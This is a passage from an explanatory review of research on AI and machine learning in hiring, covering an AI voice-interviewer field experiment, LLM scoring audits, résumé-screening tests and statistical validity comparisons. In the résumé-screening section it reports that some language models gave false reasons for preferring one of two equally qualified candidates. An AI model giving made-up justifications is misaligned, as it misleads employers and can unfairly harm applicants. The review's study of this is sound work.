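From March to June 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. A voice agent was to conduct the interview for 40,103 applications and a human recruiter for 13,557. For the rest, the applicant could choose between the two. The agent and the recruiters followed the same guide of up to 14 topics, and the agent said at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test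 and decided whether to offer a job.

The experiment therefore tests whether recruiters make better choices when an AI has collected the information, rather than testing an AI's score. The firm judged its hires by whether they started the job and whether they were still employed a month later.

Of all the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 5.42% had a job a month after starting, compared with 4.62% of those assigned to a human. That is a difference of 17%. The counts at each stage show where it arose:

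| Stage | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer, of all applicants | 9.7% | 8.7% |
| Accepted, of those with an offer | 92% | 94% |
| Started work, of those who accepted | 73% | 69% |
| Still employed after a month, of those who started | 82% | 82% |

The gain came from more offers and from more people turning up and getting through the checks and training. Once people had started, those the AI had interviewed were no more likely to stay. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's business school, Chicago Booth, says that AI-interviewed applicants who accepted an offer and started the job were 6% more likely to stay a month. In the paper, the 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started.

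Equal retention is still a good result, because the recruiters hired a larger share of the AI group. If they had only lowered their standards, the extra hires should have been weaker and left sooner. The AI's interviews may have revealed good applicants whom human interviewers would have missed. Alternatively, recruiters' judgements of borderline applicants may be poor predictors of who will stay, in which case hiring more of these applicants would not change retention. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

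Transcripts give some support to the first explanation. Half of the AI's interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Recruiters ended interviews early much more often, usually because the applicant failed some requirement. In 5% of the AI's interviews the applicant refused to talk to a machine, and in 7% the system broke down, yet the group interviewed by the AI still did better overall. The AI seems to have asked everyone the same questions, as structured interviews are supposed to, more reliably than recruiters with a script did.

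The recruiters gave AI-interviewed applicants higher marks on average than the other applicants, mostly by giving medium marks instead of low ones. When deciding on these applicants, they also relied less on the interview marks and more on the language test, so some of the benefit may have come from the test.

Staying a month is also a weak measure of performance. Call centres have very high turnover, so retention is valuable to the firm, but mediocre workers can stay and good ones can leave for better jobs. The employer initiated about 41% of departures, mainly for absence or failed performance checks, and this share was almost the same in both groups.

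In their revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that hired workers in the AI group were no less productive. This suggests that the firm got more workers of about the same quality. Jabarian also told Chicago Booth that the people hired did well with customers. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) gives slightly updated figures, with job starts and one-month retention both up 18%, and notes that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one type of job. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG Global Solutions.

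Avery and colleagues mention another experiment with live AI interviews. It compared how human evaluators later judged applicants who had an AI interview and applicants who had none. This can show that an AI interview helps a firm pick people its own interviewers will like, but not whether those people do the job well.

### Scores from general-purpose language models

HireVue's published system uses a 2019 language model and needs thousands of human ratings for each competency. A general-purpose language model needs only a scoring guide, which makes scoring much cheaper to set up but removes the step in which developers check the model against trained raters. Evidence from older systems like HireVue's may not apply to these newer ones.

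*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) reports an audit of nine models from the GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini families. The models played interviewers at Google, Meta or Amazon and rated answers to ten common interview questions, such as "Tell me about yourself". They gave 4,600 ratings on a five-point scale:

| Rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| No hire | 0% |
| Leaning no hire | 14.0% |
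| Leaning hire | 77.2% |
| Hire | 8.4% |
| Strong hire | 0.4% |

A standard way to estimate how many points of a scale are effectively in use is to sum −p × ln(p) over the ratings, where p is each rating's share, and raise e to that sum. The result would be 5 if the models had used all five ratings equally. Here the sum is .707 and the result is 2.03, so the five-point scale carried about as much information as a two-point one.

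This does not necessarily mean that the models are poor judges. All ten answers were meant to be good, so a fair judge might well give most of them the same rating. They came from an interview-preparation page on the code-sharing site GitHub that more than 8,000 users had marked as a favourite. An audit with weak, average and excellent answers would be a much better test of whether the models can tell applicants apart.

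If the models did bunch real applicants in the same way, validity would fall moderately. Suppose a model's precise underlying scores for the answers follow a bell curve and are converted to ratings in the proportions shown above. The ratings would correlate about .81 with the underlying scores, and a validity of .30 would fall to about .24. Averaging the ratings of several answers would recover some of the loss.

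Inconsistent scoring can reduce validity more. The audit measured how well repeated ratings of the same answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-pro scored .85, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored .16, and four of the models scored below .50. Noise in a predictor multiplies its validity by the square root of its reliability. If an employer used a single rating, a validity of .30 would fall to .12 with a reliability of .16, and to .28 with a reliability of .85. These reliabilities are probably too low, because the answers covered a narrow range and reliability depends on how much the answers really differ.

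Software can rate the same answer many times, which people cannot do cheaply. Averaging ten ratings from the least consistent model would raise its reliability from .16 to about .66, and the validity in the example from .12 to .24. Averaging would not reduce the disagreement between models, which was also large. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro come from the same company, but their rankings of the ten answers had a correlation of only about .25, while some pairs of models from different companies reached .87. Ten answers are too few to estimate any of these figures precisely, but an employer that switches versions should check whether its ranking of applicants has changed.

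The audit's design does not support its claim that identical answers got ratings up to two points apart depending on the type of question. Each question had its own answer, so the gap may simply be due to some answers being better than others.

The audit has no human ratings of the same answers and no data on job performance, so it doesn't directly test validity. A study that tested validity directly would give the model recorded interviews from real applicants, fix the instructions and model version in advance, keep the scores from the people who hire and supervise, and compare the scores with job performance months later. It would also have a group of trained people rate the same interviews, a comparison missing from HireVue's five studies.

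## How well do models that read résumés or combine test scores predict performance?

Most of what an employer knows about a new applicant is text, such as a work history, reasons for leaving past jobs and sometimes written answers to questions. A developer can fit a model to this text to predict either the later performance of people the firm hired or the scores trained raters gave. An employer can instead use a language model to score the text without fitting the model first. Machine learning can also set the weights used to combine ordinary test scores.

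### Models fitted to work histories

Sajjadiani, Sojourner and colleagues (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Translate Applicant Work History into Predictors of Performance*, studied people who applied for teaching jobs at Minneapolis Public Schools between 2007 and 2013. The University of Minnesota, where the researchers worked, reports that the district hired 2,225 of the 16,071 applicants. The study had a predictive design. The researchers measured performance using ratings by expert observers, evaluations by students, and value-added, an estimate of how much a teacher raises students' test scores beyond what their earlier results would suggest. They also recorded how long each teacher stayed.

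They turned each application into a few measures that a person can understand. To score relevance, they matched every past job to an occupation in a US Department of Labor database, which describes the knowledge, skills and abilities each occupation needs. They then calculated how far that occupation's profile is from a teacher's, weighting each job by how long the person held it and how long ago they left. A text model sorted the reasons people gave for leaving into escaping a bad job, moving to a better one, losing the job and other reasons.

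In a January 2019 presentation, the researchers reported these regression coefficients, among others:

| Measure taken from the application | Value-added | Observers' ratings | Students' evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of past work | .11 | .05 | −.04 |
| Left to escape bad jobs | −.11 | −.17 | −.14 |
| Left for better jobs | .09 | .09 | .09 |
| Persistence in past jobs | .08 | .08 | .00 |
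| Advanced degree | −.02 | .18 | .02 |
| Years of experience | .02 | −.09 | −.08 |
| Number of teachers | 866 | 1,728 | 1,342 |

Of these measures, only the reasons for leaving were related in the same direction to all three outcomes. Observers gave higher ratings to teachers with advanced degrees, but those teachers' students gained no more on tests. The observers may have noticed good teaching that tests don't measure, or they may have given credit for the degree itself. Years of experience predicted very little, which fits the average validity of .07 in Sackett and colleagues' revised list. In Florida State University's *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance*, Chad Van Iddekinge says the measures of experience that many organisations use are also poor predictors.

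The researchers tested the whole model 200 times, each time fitting it on some of the teachers and applying it to the rest. In the test groups, the teachers the model recommended had value-added 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, that gap implies a correlation of about .14 if the model recommended half the teachers and about .11 if it recommended a tenth. The gap was 0.27 for observers' ratings and 0.08 for students' evaluations. The model is a weak predictor, but it costs very little to run. The researchers valued the gain at $44,000 or more in students' future earnings for each year of teaching.

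The model picked different teachers depending on which outcome it predicted. A version that predicted retention picked teachers who stayed 3.5 years longer than the others. Observers rated those teachers 0.13 lower than the rest, and students rated them 0.08 lower.

The researchers also tried to account for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. Applicants who faced few or weak competitors had a better chance of being hired for reasons unrelated to their own ability. Comparing them with applicants who faced strong competition gives an estimate of how much the hiring process distorted the relation between applications and performance. Unlike a correction with the U ratio, this method does not need the spread of scores among applicants, but it assumes that the competition an applicant faced was unrelated to how well that person would teach.

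Most employers that screen by software look for keywords instead. Shafiq (2026), in *Decision Traces*, tested whether keywords predicted which agents would reach a company-set sales threshold at a large US insurer that hired 10,765 agents between 2022 and 2025. Of the 3,597 skills that appeared on enough profiles to test, none predicted reaching the threshold after a correction for the number of tests, and 30 predicted missing it. Among agents with insurance experience, 28.0% reached the threshold, compared with 33.7% of those without.

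These results are weaker evidence against keywords than they seem. Because there were so many tests, a skill counted only if its p-value was below about 1 in 70,000, and many skills appeared on only a handful of profiles. The gap for insurance experience is small, equivalent to a correlation of about −.05, and may come from how the company hired. If managers preferred experienced applicants, the inexperienced ones they hired were probably unusually good.

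Shafiq's company sells the behavioural score that the insurer used alongside keywords. Among 677 agents who had none of the usual keywords but scored at least 75 out of 100 on that measure, 33.7% reached the threshold, only about one percentage point above the average for all agents.

### Models fitted to raters' scores

For written answers, developers have usually trained models to reproduce the scores of trained raters, as HireVue did for recorded interviews. Campion and colleagues did this in 2016 with applicants' descriptions of their past accomplishments. The model's scores correlated .64 on average with the raters' scores, about as high as the correlation between two raters' scores, and the researchers estimated that the employer would save $210,000 a year. The .64 measures agreement with raters, not how well the scores predict job performance.

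*Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reviews this study and later ones, including some of Campion's own. He highlights a 2024 study in which a model scored applicants' accounts of their past experience. Adding those scores improved the prediction of job performance and reduced differences in passing rates between groups. Campion considers this especially promising because improving one has usually meant giving up some of the other.

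Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, combined six projects by separate teams. Most of the authors worked for test vendors or for employers that use such tests. In three of the projects, the team trained a model on raters' scores and then compared the model's scores with supervisors' ratings of job performance:

| Job | What the model scored | People | Design | Model's observed validity | Raters' observed validity |
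|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line managers at four companies | Emails written in a simulated day's work | 156 | Concurrent | .27 and .24 | .16 and .19 |
| Managers at one employer | Answers to two written questions | 260 | Predictive | .07 | Not measured |
| Interns and recent graduates at a technology company | Five spoken answers, transcribed | 290 | Concurrent | .12 | .13 |

The first row has two figures because the exercises measured two skills, coaching and influencing. For both skills, the model predicted supervisors' ratings better than the human assessors whose scores it had learned to copy. This is possible because a model applies the same rule to everyone, which removes some of the assessors' inconsistency. When people took the exercise again about two years later, the model's two scores correlated .62 on average, compared with .32 for the assessors' scores. But 156 people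 are too few to settle whether the model predicts better, because chance alone would often produce gaps of .11 and .05 between two overlapping scores in a group that size.

The managers in the second row wrote answers about problems such as competition between colleagues. The model's scores closely matched the raters' scores on most of the ten qualities, with correlations as high as .92, but had almost no relation to later performance. The .07 correlation is for the average of two qualities, collaboration and developing internal talent, and was not statistically significant. The employer chose those two partly because they had the strongest relation to job performance. If it judged that relation on the same 260 managers, even .07 is probably too high. The team had no performance data for the raters' own scores, so the weakness could lie in the model, the raters or the questions.

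For the technology company, corrections raised the model's validity from .12 to .23. Dividing by the square root of the interrater reliability (.52) gives .17, and the rest of the increase comes from a correction for range restriction. Some restriction is plausible because the company had hired these people using tests and structured interviews. Among the 135 people with complete data, adding the model to the company's existing tests raised the share of variance in performance explained from 2.4% to 5.2%.

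That project used 40 psychologists as raters, and any two of them agreed only weakly, with a reliability between .21 and .29 depending on the skill. The paper reports a reliability above .90 for their averaged scores, but that matches an average over all 40 raters. Only five or six rated each person, so the real figure is nearer .67. The model's scores correlated about .70 with those averages. Comparing that correlation with the agreement between individual raters makes the model look more impressive than it is, because an average of several ratings is more reliable than a single rating.

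The three projects have an average observed validity of about .13, weighted by the number of people. In his review, Campion estimates that machine-learning scores are about as valid as mental ability tests, whose validity he gives as about .20 before corrections. The studies he lists include HireVue's five, which averaged .24. Only the smallest of the three projects above reached .20.

#### Long answers and new questions

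Longer answers tend to get higher scores. In the email exercise, length correlated .50 on average with the assessors' scores and .74 with the model's. Campion and Campion (2023), in *Machine learning applications to personnel selection*, argue that length may reflect real content, because more skilled candidates have more to describe. The technology company's data do not support that, since the length of spoken answers correlated −.01 with overall job performance. That result may not apply to written answers, though, and nobody measured how length related to performance in the email exercise.

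A model's scores also agree less with human ratings when the employer changes the questions. Another team in Koenig and colleagues' article trained models on 7,017 answers to seven questions about customer service. When models were trained and tested on the same question, their scores correlated .75 on average with the raters' scores. The average fell to .47 when models were trained on other questions in the same format and tested on a new one, and for one question the correlation was .04. Adding 200 to 267 rated answers to the new question to the training data raised the average to .65. An employer that rotates questions to prevent cheating would therefore benefit from having people rate a few hundred answers to each new one for training.

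### What "accuracy" means in these studies

Many machine-learning studies predict a category, such as whether someone leaves within a year, and report accuracy (the share of predictions that match the recorded outcome) instead of a correlation. *Classification Performance of Supervised Machine Learning to Predict Human Resource Management Outcomes* (Vanhove, Graham and colleagues, 2025) pooled 6,605 such results from 249 studies. It found that accuracy is higher when one outcome is much more common than the other, so a high figure can be misleading.

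If 10% of new employees quit in their first year, a model that predicts everyone will stay is right 90% of the time but identifies nobody who leaves. Two other measures can be used to detect this problem: precision, the share of people flagged as leavers who do leave, and recall, the share of leavers whom the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Vanhove and colleagues found that F1 and precision fall when outcomes are unbalanced, and suggest that these two measures may be better estimates of true performance.

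Researchers also measure prediction with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of .50 is no better than guessing, and with some assumptions an AUC can be converted into a correlation. At the insurer, a personality test had an AUC of .647 for reaching the sales threshold, or a correlation of about .24. The company gave that test only where managers chose to use it, and 229 agents had been in the job long enough to be counted. Keyword screening had an AUC of .558, or a correlation of about .10.

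These measures show how well a model predicts job performance only if the recorded outcome is performance. A model can be 90% accurate at predicting which applicants a recruiter invited to interview, but that shows only how well it reproduces the recruiter's decisions.

Vanhove and colleagues found that random forests and boosting, which combine many decision trees, performed best overall. Adding predictors helped only when they carried useful information, and the size of the training sample made little clear difference.

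### Language models as résumé screeners

An employer that gives résumés to a general-purpose language model does no fitting and often doesn't check the results. Testing such a screener is hard because nobody knows which of two real applicants is better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building pairs of résumés designed so that one is better.

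The researchers split the qualifications in 186 job advertisements into required and preferred. A language model wrote a basic résumé that met exactly the requirements. It then made a weaker version by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and a stronger version by adding the same number of preferred ones. The stronger candidate in each pair had all the weaker one's qualifications and at least one more. Nine models then compared the candidates and could pick one or decline to choose.

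The researchers use "criterion validity" to mean the share of pairs in which a model picked the stronger candidate. The table gives this share for seven of the nine models, averaging the results for résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Errors in which the model declined to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .90 | .98 | .99 | 93% |
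| GPT-5 | .87 | .96 | .99 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .85 | .95 | .98 | 94% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | .70 | .89 | .93 | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | .55 | .82 | .92 | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .47 | .72 | .82 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .66 | .76 | .77 | 35% |

Across all pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger candidate 96% of the time. Some of the low figures come from models declining to choose. Llama 3.3 picked the stronger candidate less than half the time on the closest pairs, but across all pairs it was right about 97% of the time when it made a choice. Llama 3.1, a much smaller model, often chose the weaker candidate.

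When the researchers repeated the test with harder material, real résumés that people had posted on Reddit, the average share of correct choices dropped by .09. For GPT-5, it fell from .94 to .87 in software engineering jobs. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger and newer models did better in the test, so current ones would probably score higher.

The researchers also paired candidates who had the same qualifications but different names or memberships that suggested race or gender. The correct response was to decline to choose, which GPT-5 did 98% of the time for software jobs and Llama 3.1 did 18% of the time. Some models gave false reasons for their choice, such as better formatting when the formatting was the same. When forced to choose, the models picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

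#### Why .96 is not a validity of .96

Castleman and colleagues use "criterion validity" to mean the proportion of correct choices a model makes, and they did not measure anyone's job performance. Their scores therefore can't be compared with the .42 for structured interviews, which is an estimated correlation with job performance. A good screener has to detect differences in qualifications, and those differences also have to matter for the work. They tested only whether models can detect the differences, and they describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient.

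A screener can score very well on a test like this and still predict job performance poorly. Years of experience, for example, has an average validity of .07. A screener that always picks the more experienced of two applicants would score a perfect 1.00, but if experience and performance both follow a bell curve, it would pick the better worker about 52% of the time.

The pairs also leave out the choices that recruiters find hard, such as between an applicant with a better degree and one with more relevant experience. The test has no right answer for such a pair, so it cannot show how a model weighs one qualification against another. A model fitted to past employees' performance can learn something about that weighting from the data, whereas an unfitted model relies on whatever it absorbed from its training text.

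A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that misses a clear difference in stated qualifications, or makes up reasons to prefer one of two equally qualified candidates, adds noise to any ranking. Employers can run the same test on their own job advertisements before using a model.

Testing validity in the ordinary sense requires later performance data for real applicants. Avery and colleagues followed up the applicants whose résumés their commercial tool had scored, but recorded only their employment, not their job performance.

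### Combining test scores

Many employers already have several scores for each applicant, and vendors offer machine learning as a better way to combine them. It can improve predictions only a little, because simple combinations already predict performance almost as well as the best possible one.

Take four tests with observed validities of .30, .25, .20 and .15, where each pair of tests correlates .25. An employer that standardises the scores and adds them up, giving each the same weight, gets a total with a validity of

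(.30 + .25 + .20 + .15) / √(4 + 12 × .25) = .90 / 2.65 = .34

The 4 and the 12 × .25 under the square root are the variance of the total: one unit for each test, plus .25 for each of the 12 ordered pairs of tests. The best possible weights would give .36. Nobody knows the best weights in advance, so a regression has to estimate them from a sample, and part of what it learns is chance. A standard formula gives the validity that its weights would have among new people:

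| Method of weighting | Validity among new people |
|---|---|
| Regression fitted on 60 people | .32 |
| Regression fitted on 100 people | .33 |
| Equal weights, with no fitting | .34 |
| Regression fitted on 150 people | .34 |
| Regression fitted on 500 people | .36 |
| Best possible weights | .36 |

With the 40 to 70 people of a typical validity study, adding up the scores would predict performance better than regression. With 500 people, regression predicts nearly as well as the scores allow, so a more advanced method would add almost nothing unless the relation between scores and performance is not a straight line.

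Campion argues that the relationship between a trait and job performance doesn't always follow a straight line. Very high extraversion, for example, may be as much of a drawback as very low extraversion. Methods built on decision trees can find such patterns without anyone specifying them, but the search takes more data because a flexible model has more to estimate and can fit chance variation in more ways.

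Landers and colleagues (2023) simulated scores for 1.2 billion participants in validation studies, covering 31,752 combinations of selection systems and scoring methods. They compared how well modern machine learning and ordinary regression predicted performance for people whose data were not used to fit the models. Machine learning's most consistent advantage was dropping tests that added nothing, which shortens the battery. On average, it improved prediction from whole test scores only when the study had fewer than about three people per test. For models that use individual test questions, Campion and Campion put the limit at about 14 people per question.

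For a battery of six tests, the first limit means fewer than 18 people, which is too few for any method. The second limit matters more in practice. An employer that scores 100 separate questions would need about 1,400 people before ordinary regression predicted as well as machine learning, and few employers have that many. Machine learning does better below that number because methods such as ridge regression, which HireVue also used, limit overfitting.

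Simulated participants have only the relationships that researchers build in, so real data are a useful check. One team in Koenig and colleagues' article had an unusually large dataset, covering 86,253 warehouse workers at an e-commerce company based in China. Applicants had packed orders, loaded cargo and stocked shelves in a job simulation and answered questions about their work history, which gave the team 130 predictors. The company recorded workers' output and errors in their first three months and whether they left in the first month, but more than half of this information was missing.

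| Outcome, among workers not used for fitting | Ordinary regression | Lasso regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity (correlation) | .17 | .17 | .14 | .13 |
| Quality (correlation) | .10 | .11 | .10 | .05 |
| Leaving in the first month (AUC) | .50 | .51 | .50 | .51 |

Lasso, a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero, did as well as ordinary regression and better than the tree methods. This result would be expected from Landers and colleagues' simulation, because the training set for productivity had about 250 people per predictor, far above their limit.

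Fitting weights to data helped the company, though the more complex algorithms did not. Its old scoring rule, which experts wrote by hand, correlated .08 with productivity and .03 with quality. Lasso roughly doubled the first correlation and more than tripled the second.

The claimed improvement for turnover is less convincing. The team reported that the fitted turnover score correlated −.09 with leaving, compared with −.02 for the old rule, but these correlations were calculated on the full sample, including the workers used to fit the model. With a training set of 16,646 people, an ordinary regression on 130 predictors that were pure noise would show a correlation of about .09 on its own data. Among workers not used to fit the model, the AUC was .51, barely better than guessing. The company still gave turnover 70% of the weight in its final score because reducing turnover was its priority.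 The combined score correlated .09 with productivity, about half the correlation of the productivity model alone.

Campion and Campion conclude that the greatest opportunity for machine learning in hiring is to score information that employers have mostly neglected, such as text, rather than trying to get more out of existing test scores.

### Penalties for group differences

Some developers, HireVue among them, add a penalty for gaps between demographic groups to the quantity that the model minimises:

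sum of squared errors + λ × (difference between the groups' average scores)²

A larger λ makes the model accept worse predictions for a smaller gap.

Suppose two uncorrelated scores each have a validity of .30. One group averages 0.8 standard deviations above the other on the first score, and the two groups have the same average on the second.

| Weight on first score : second score | Validity of the total | Gap between groups |
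|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | .42 | 0.57 |
| 1 : 2 | .40 | 0.36 |
| 1 : 4 | .36 | 0.19 |
| 0 : 1 | .30 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the model would use equal weights. A mild penalty cuts the gap by more than a third and validity by only 5%. Closing the gap completely cuts validity by 29%. Reducing the gap lowers validity less when the employer has other good predictors with small gaps, and more when the score with the gap is the only strong predictor.

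In studies with real data, such adjustments have slightly reduced both differences in passing rates and validity, according to Campion's summary of Rottman and colleagues (2023) and three projects in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (2023). One of the three projects changed the training data instead of the formula, adding extra copies of high-performing minority applicants, and it also slightly reduced both the difference in passing rates and the model's accuracy. At the technology company, adding a penalty lowered the model's correlation with raters by .04 on average and slightly narrowed ethnic gaps.

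In another project, Zhang and colleagues showed that if two groups differ in their average performance ratings, a method that entirely removes the gap in their scores must create what psychologists call predictive bias. For example, if two equally large groups differ by 0.30 standard deviations, a model that must give both the same average forecast will forecast 0.15 too low for the higher-rated group and 0.15 too high for the other. A larger sample would not fix this. Campion and Campion add that removing the gap may reduce validity and penalise high-scoring members of minority groups.

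Whether that is a fault depends on how accurate the ratings are. If the 0.30 reflects real differences in performance, the forecasts are wrong. If supervisors underrate one group by 0.30 and the groups perform equally well, the penalised model forecasts real performance better, but it would look worse in a validity study that used those ratings. Campion and Campion also warn employers about vendors whose adjustments amount to scoring each group against its own average, which the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits.

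## How do learned and classic methods compare on the same footing?

Most studies of learned predictors report observed validities, while the figures people quote for classic methods are nearly always corrected. Comparing them directly makes the learned score look worse than it is, and overcorrecting the learned score makes it look better than it is. The table compares HireVue's average of .24 for automated video interviews with structured interviews scored by people, using different pairs of published or calculated numbers.

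| Figures compared | Automated interviews | Structured interviews | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed against the 1998 estimate | .24 | .51 | 47% |
| Observed against the revised estimate | .24 | .42 | 57% |
| Observed against observed | .24 | .32 | 75% |
| Both corrected for noisy ratings | .31 | .42 | 74% |
| Automated figure also corrected with a U ratio of 1.5 | .44 | .42 | 105% |

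The automated figure in every row comes from the same five employers. Automated interviews deliver about three-quarters of the improvement that structured interviews do, whether both figures are observed or both are corrected. The corrected figure of .31 is the observed .24 divided by the square root of .60, the usual interrater reliability.

Automated interviews predict job performance as well as ability tests or better, depending on which ability-test estimate is used. Their estimated validity of .31 equals the revised estimate for ability tests from twentieth-century data and is above the .22 that *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports for this century. The observed validities are .24 for automated interviews, .24 for the twentieth-century ability-test studies and .16 for the newer ones.

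### The benchmark in Campion's review

Campion concludes from the published research that machine learning predicts job performance "as well as or better than existing hiring procedures". However, his numerical comparison is only with ability tests, whose validity he puts at about .20 observed and .40 corrected, citing a 2007 article.

The .20 is reasonable, since it lies between the .24 from older studies and the .16 from newer ones. The .40 is out of date. Correcting .20 for noisy ratings gives only .26, and raising that to .40 requires a range-restriction correction with a U ratio of about 1.6. Sackett and colleagues rejected corrections of that size for most studies in 2022. Readers who think learned scores have matched a standard of .40 will expect far too much of them.

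Predicting job performance as well as ability tests do also means less than it did in 1998, because several other methods now predict it better on average. Elsewhere in the same review, Campion is more careful, calling better prediction through new kinds of data "a provocative opportunity rather than a confirmed finding".

### One rule for every method

The next table shows every observed average divided by the square root of .60, with no correction for range restriction. The results for the classic methods are within .02 of the published estimates, which use reliabilities from particular studies or correct some studies for range restriction.

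| Predictor | Studies | People | Observed validity | Corrected for noisy ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 105 | 7,864 | .32 | .41 |
| Job knowledge tests | 59 | 3,965 | .31 | .40 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | 128 | 31,852 | .30 | .39 |
| Work sample tests | 54 | 10,469 | .26 | .34 |
| **Automated video interviews** | 5 | 1,124 | .24 | .31 |
| Ability tests, 20th-century studies | 884 | 88,894 | .24 | .31 |
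| Situational judgement tests | 118 | 24,756 | .20 | .26 |
| Ability tests, 21st-century studies | 153 | 40,740 | .16 | .21 |
| **Exercise answers scored by a model** | 3 | 706 | .13 | .17 |
| Unstructured interviews | 32 | 3,125 | .13 | .17 |

The two learned predictors are in bold. Automated interviews fall in the middle of the list, and the written and spoken exercises from Koenig and colleagues' article tie for last with unstructured interviews. The table leaves out the models for warehouse workers and teachers because their criteria are output and students' progress rather than supervisors' ratings, so a reliability of .60 does not apply.

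This comparison is still uneven because the studies come from different decades. The structured-interview average of .32 pools meta-analyses published in 1994 and 2014. If interviews have become less predictive this century, as ability tests have, that average is too high a standard for a score tested in the 2020s.

### How firm is the .31?

The correction is uncertain because only two of HireVue's five employers used supervisors' ratings, and nobody reported how reliable the other three employers' measures were. If those measures had a reliability of .80, as meta-analysts of work samples assume for objective measures, the corrected average would be .28. The two studies with ratings average .21 before correction and .27 after.

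Sampling error alone means HireVue's corrected average validity could be anywhere from about .23 to .37. The choice of employers adds more uncertainty, because the validity of structured interviews averages .42 but varies between settings with a standard deviation of .19. Five randomly chosen employers using ordinary structured interviews, with as many people as HireVue had, would average .31 or less about 12% of the time. The gap between automated and human scoring could therefore come from which employers happened to be HireVue's clients.

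Liff and colleagues, most of whom worked for HireVue, say they did not register their study design or analyses in advance. They offer anonymised scores and performance data on request, so outsiders could check the five correlations.

Range restriction could push the figure up. In the four predictive studies, the people with performance data were a small fraction of the applicants whose gender the paper reports:

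| Employer | Applicants | With performance data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance sales | 1,429 | 228 | 16% |
| Sporting goods call centre | 3,373 | 165 | 5% |
| Maintenance at a manufacturer | 4,040 | 292 | 7% |
| Insurance customer service | 12,118 | 180 | 1.5% |

These shares are not hiring rates, since some people who got the job may have left or never been rated. But they suggest the employers were selective. If each had hired the top tenth on a total score that correlated .70 with the interview score, the U ratio would be about 1.3 and the .31 would rise to .39. If the employers had ignored the interview score, the .31 would barely change.

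### When the firm hired on the score it is testing

An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. The problem is worst when the score under study decided who was hired. Take a score with a validity of .31 among all applicants, and suppose the firm hires on it strictly from the top, taking about two-thirds of them. The U ratio is then about 1.5, and the correlation among those hired is

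.31 × (1/1.5) / √(1 − .31² + .31²/1.5²) = .21

Noisy ratings lower it further, to about .16. A firm that hired only the top tenth would find .13 even with perfect ratings.

Range restriction can distort a comparison even when both methods are tested on the same employees. For example, an automated interview and an ability test might each have a validity of .31 among applicants and correlate .30 with each other. If the firm hired on the interview with a U ratio of 1.5, meaning that the standard deviation of interview scores was 1.5 times as large among applicants as among those hired, the interview would correlate .21 with performance among the people hired and the ability test .27. The interview would look less predictive because the firm used it to hire, even though the two methods were equally valid among applicants.

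A correction formula can repair this only if the relation between score and performance is the same among rejected applicants as among those hired. That is hard to check for a learned predictor. For example, a résumé model might give self-taught programmers low scores because few appeared in its training data. If the firm rejects everyone with a low score, it will have no performance data on those programmers to reveal the mistake. Retraining the model on the people it helped choose doesn't help, because the new data also leave out the rejected applicants.

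### How economists work around the missing outcomes

Computer scientists and economists call this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) dealt with it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have come back to court. Cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others.

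The same method would work for recruiters. Suppose two recruiters are each randomly assigned 100 applicants, and the lenient one hires 40 while the strict one hires 20. A researcher takes the lenient recruiter's 40 hires, all of whom have performance records, and drops the 20 the model scored lowest. Both groups now contain 20 people selected from 100 similar applicants. If the lenient recruiter's remaining 20 perform better than the strict recruiter's 20, the model made the extra cuts better than the strict recruiter did.

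For bail, the researchers estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by released defendants by up to a quarter without jailing more people. In hiring, the method can show how well a model narrows down a group that a lenient recruiter accepted, but it provides no evidence about applicants whom every recruiter rejects. It also requires recruiters who differ in strictness and receive applicants at random. The Minneapolis study of teachers used a similar idea to correct for missing outcomes, with chance differences in competition in place of lenient recruiters.

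*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) tested a model that screened résumés for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. An ordinary model ranks applicants by predicted success. This one added a bonus that grew with the uncertainty of the prediction, so it sometimes picked people unlike earlier hires and learned from the results. Its picks were more diverse than those of the company's own screeners and were hired after interview at a higher rate. An ordinary model also improved the hiring rate but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

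Their outcome was whether interviewers hired the candidate, not how well the candidate performed on the job. The idea still applies to measuring validity, because an employer that deliberately hires a few people with low or uncertain scores can observe how they perform, which no formula can show. The employer will also make some weaker hires this way.

### Studies that scored the same people both ways

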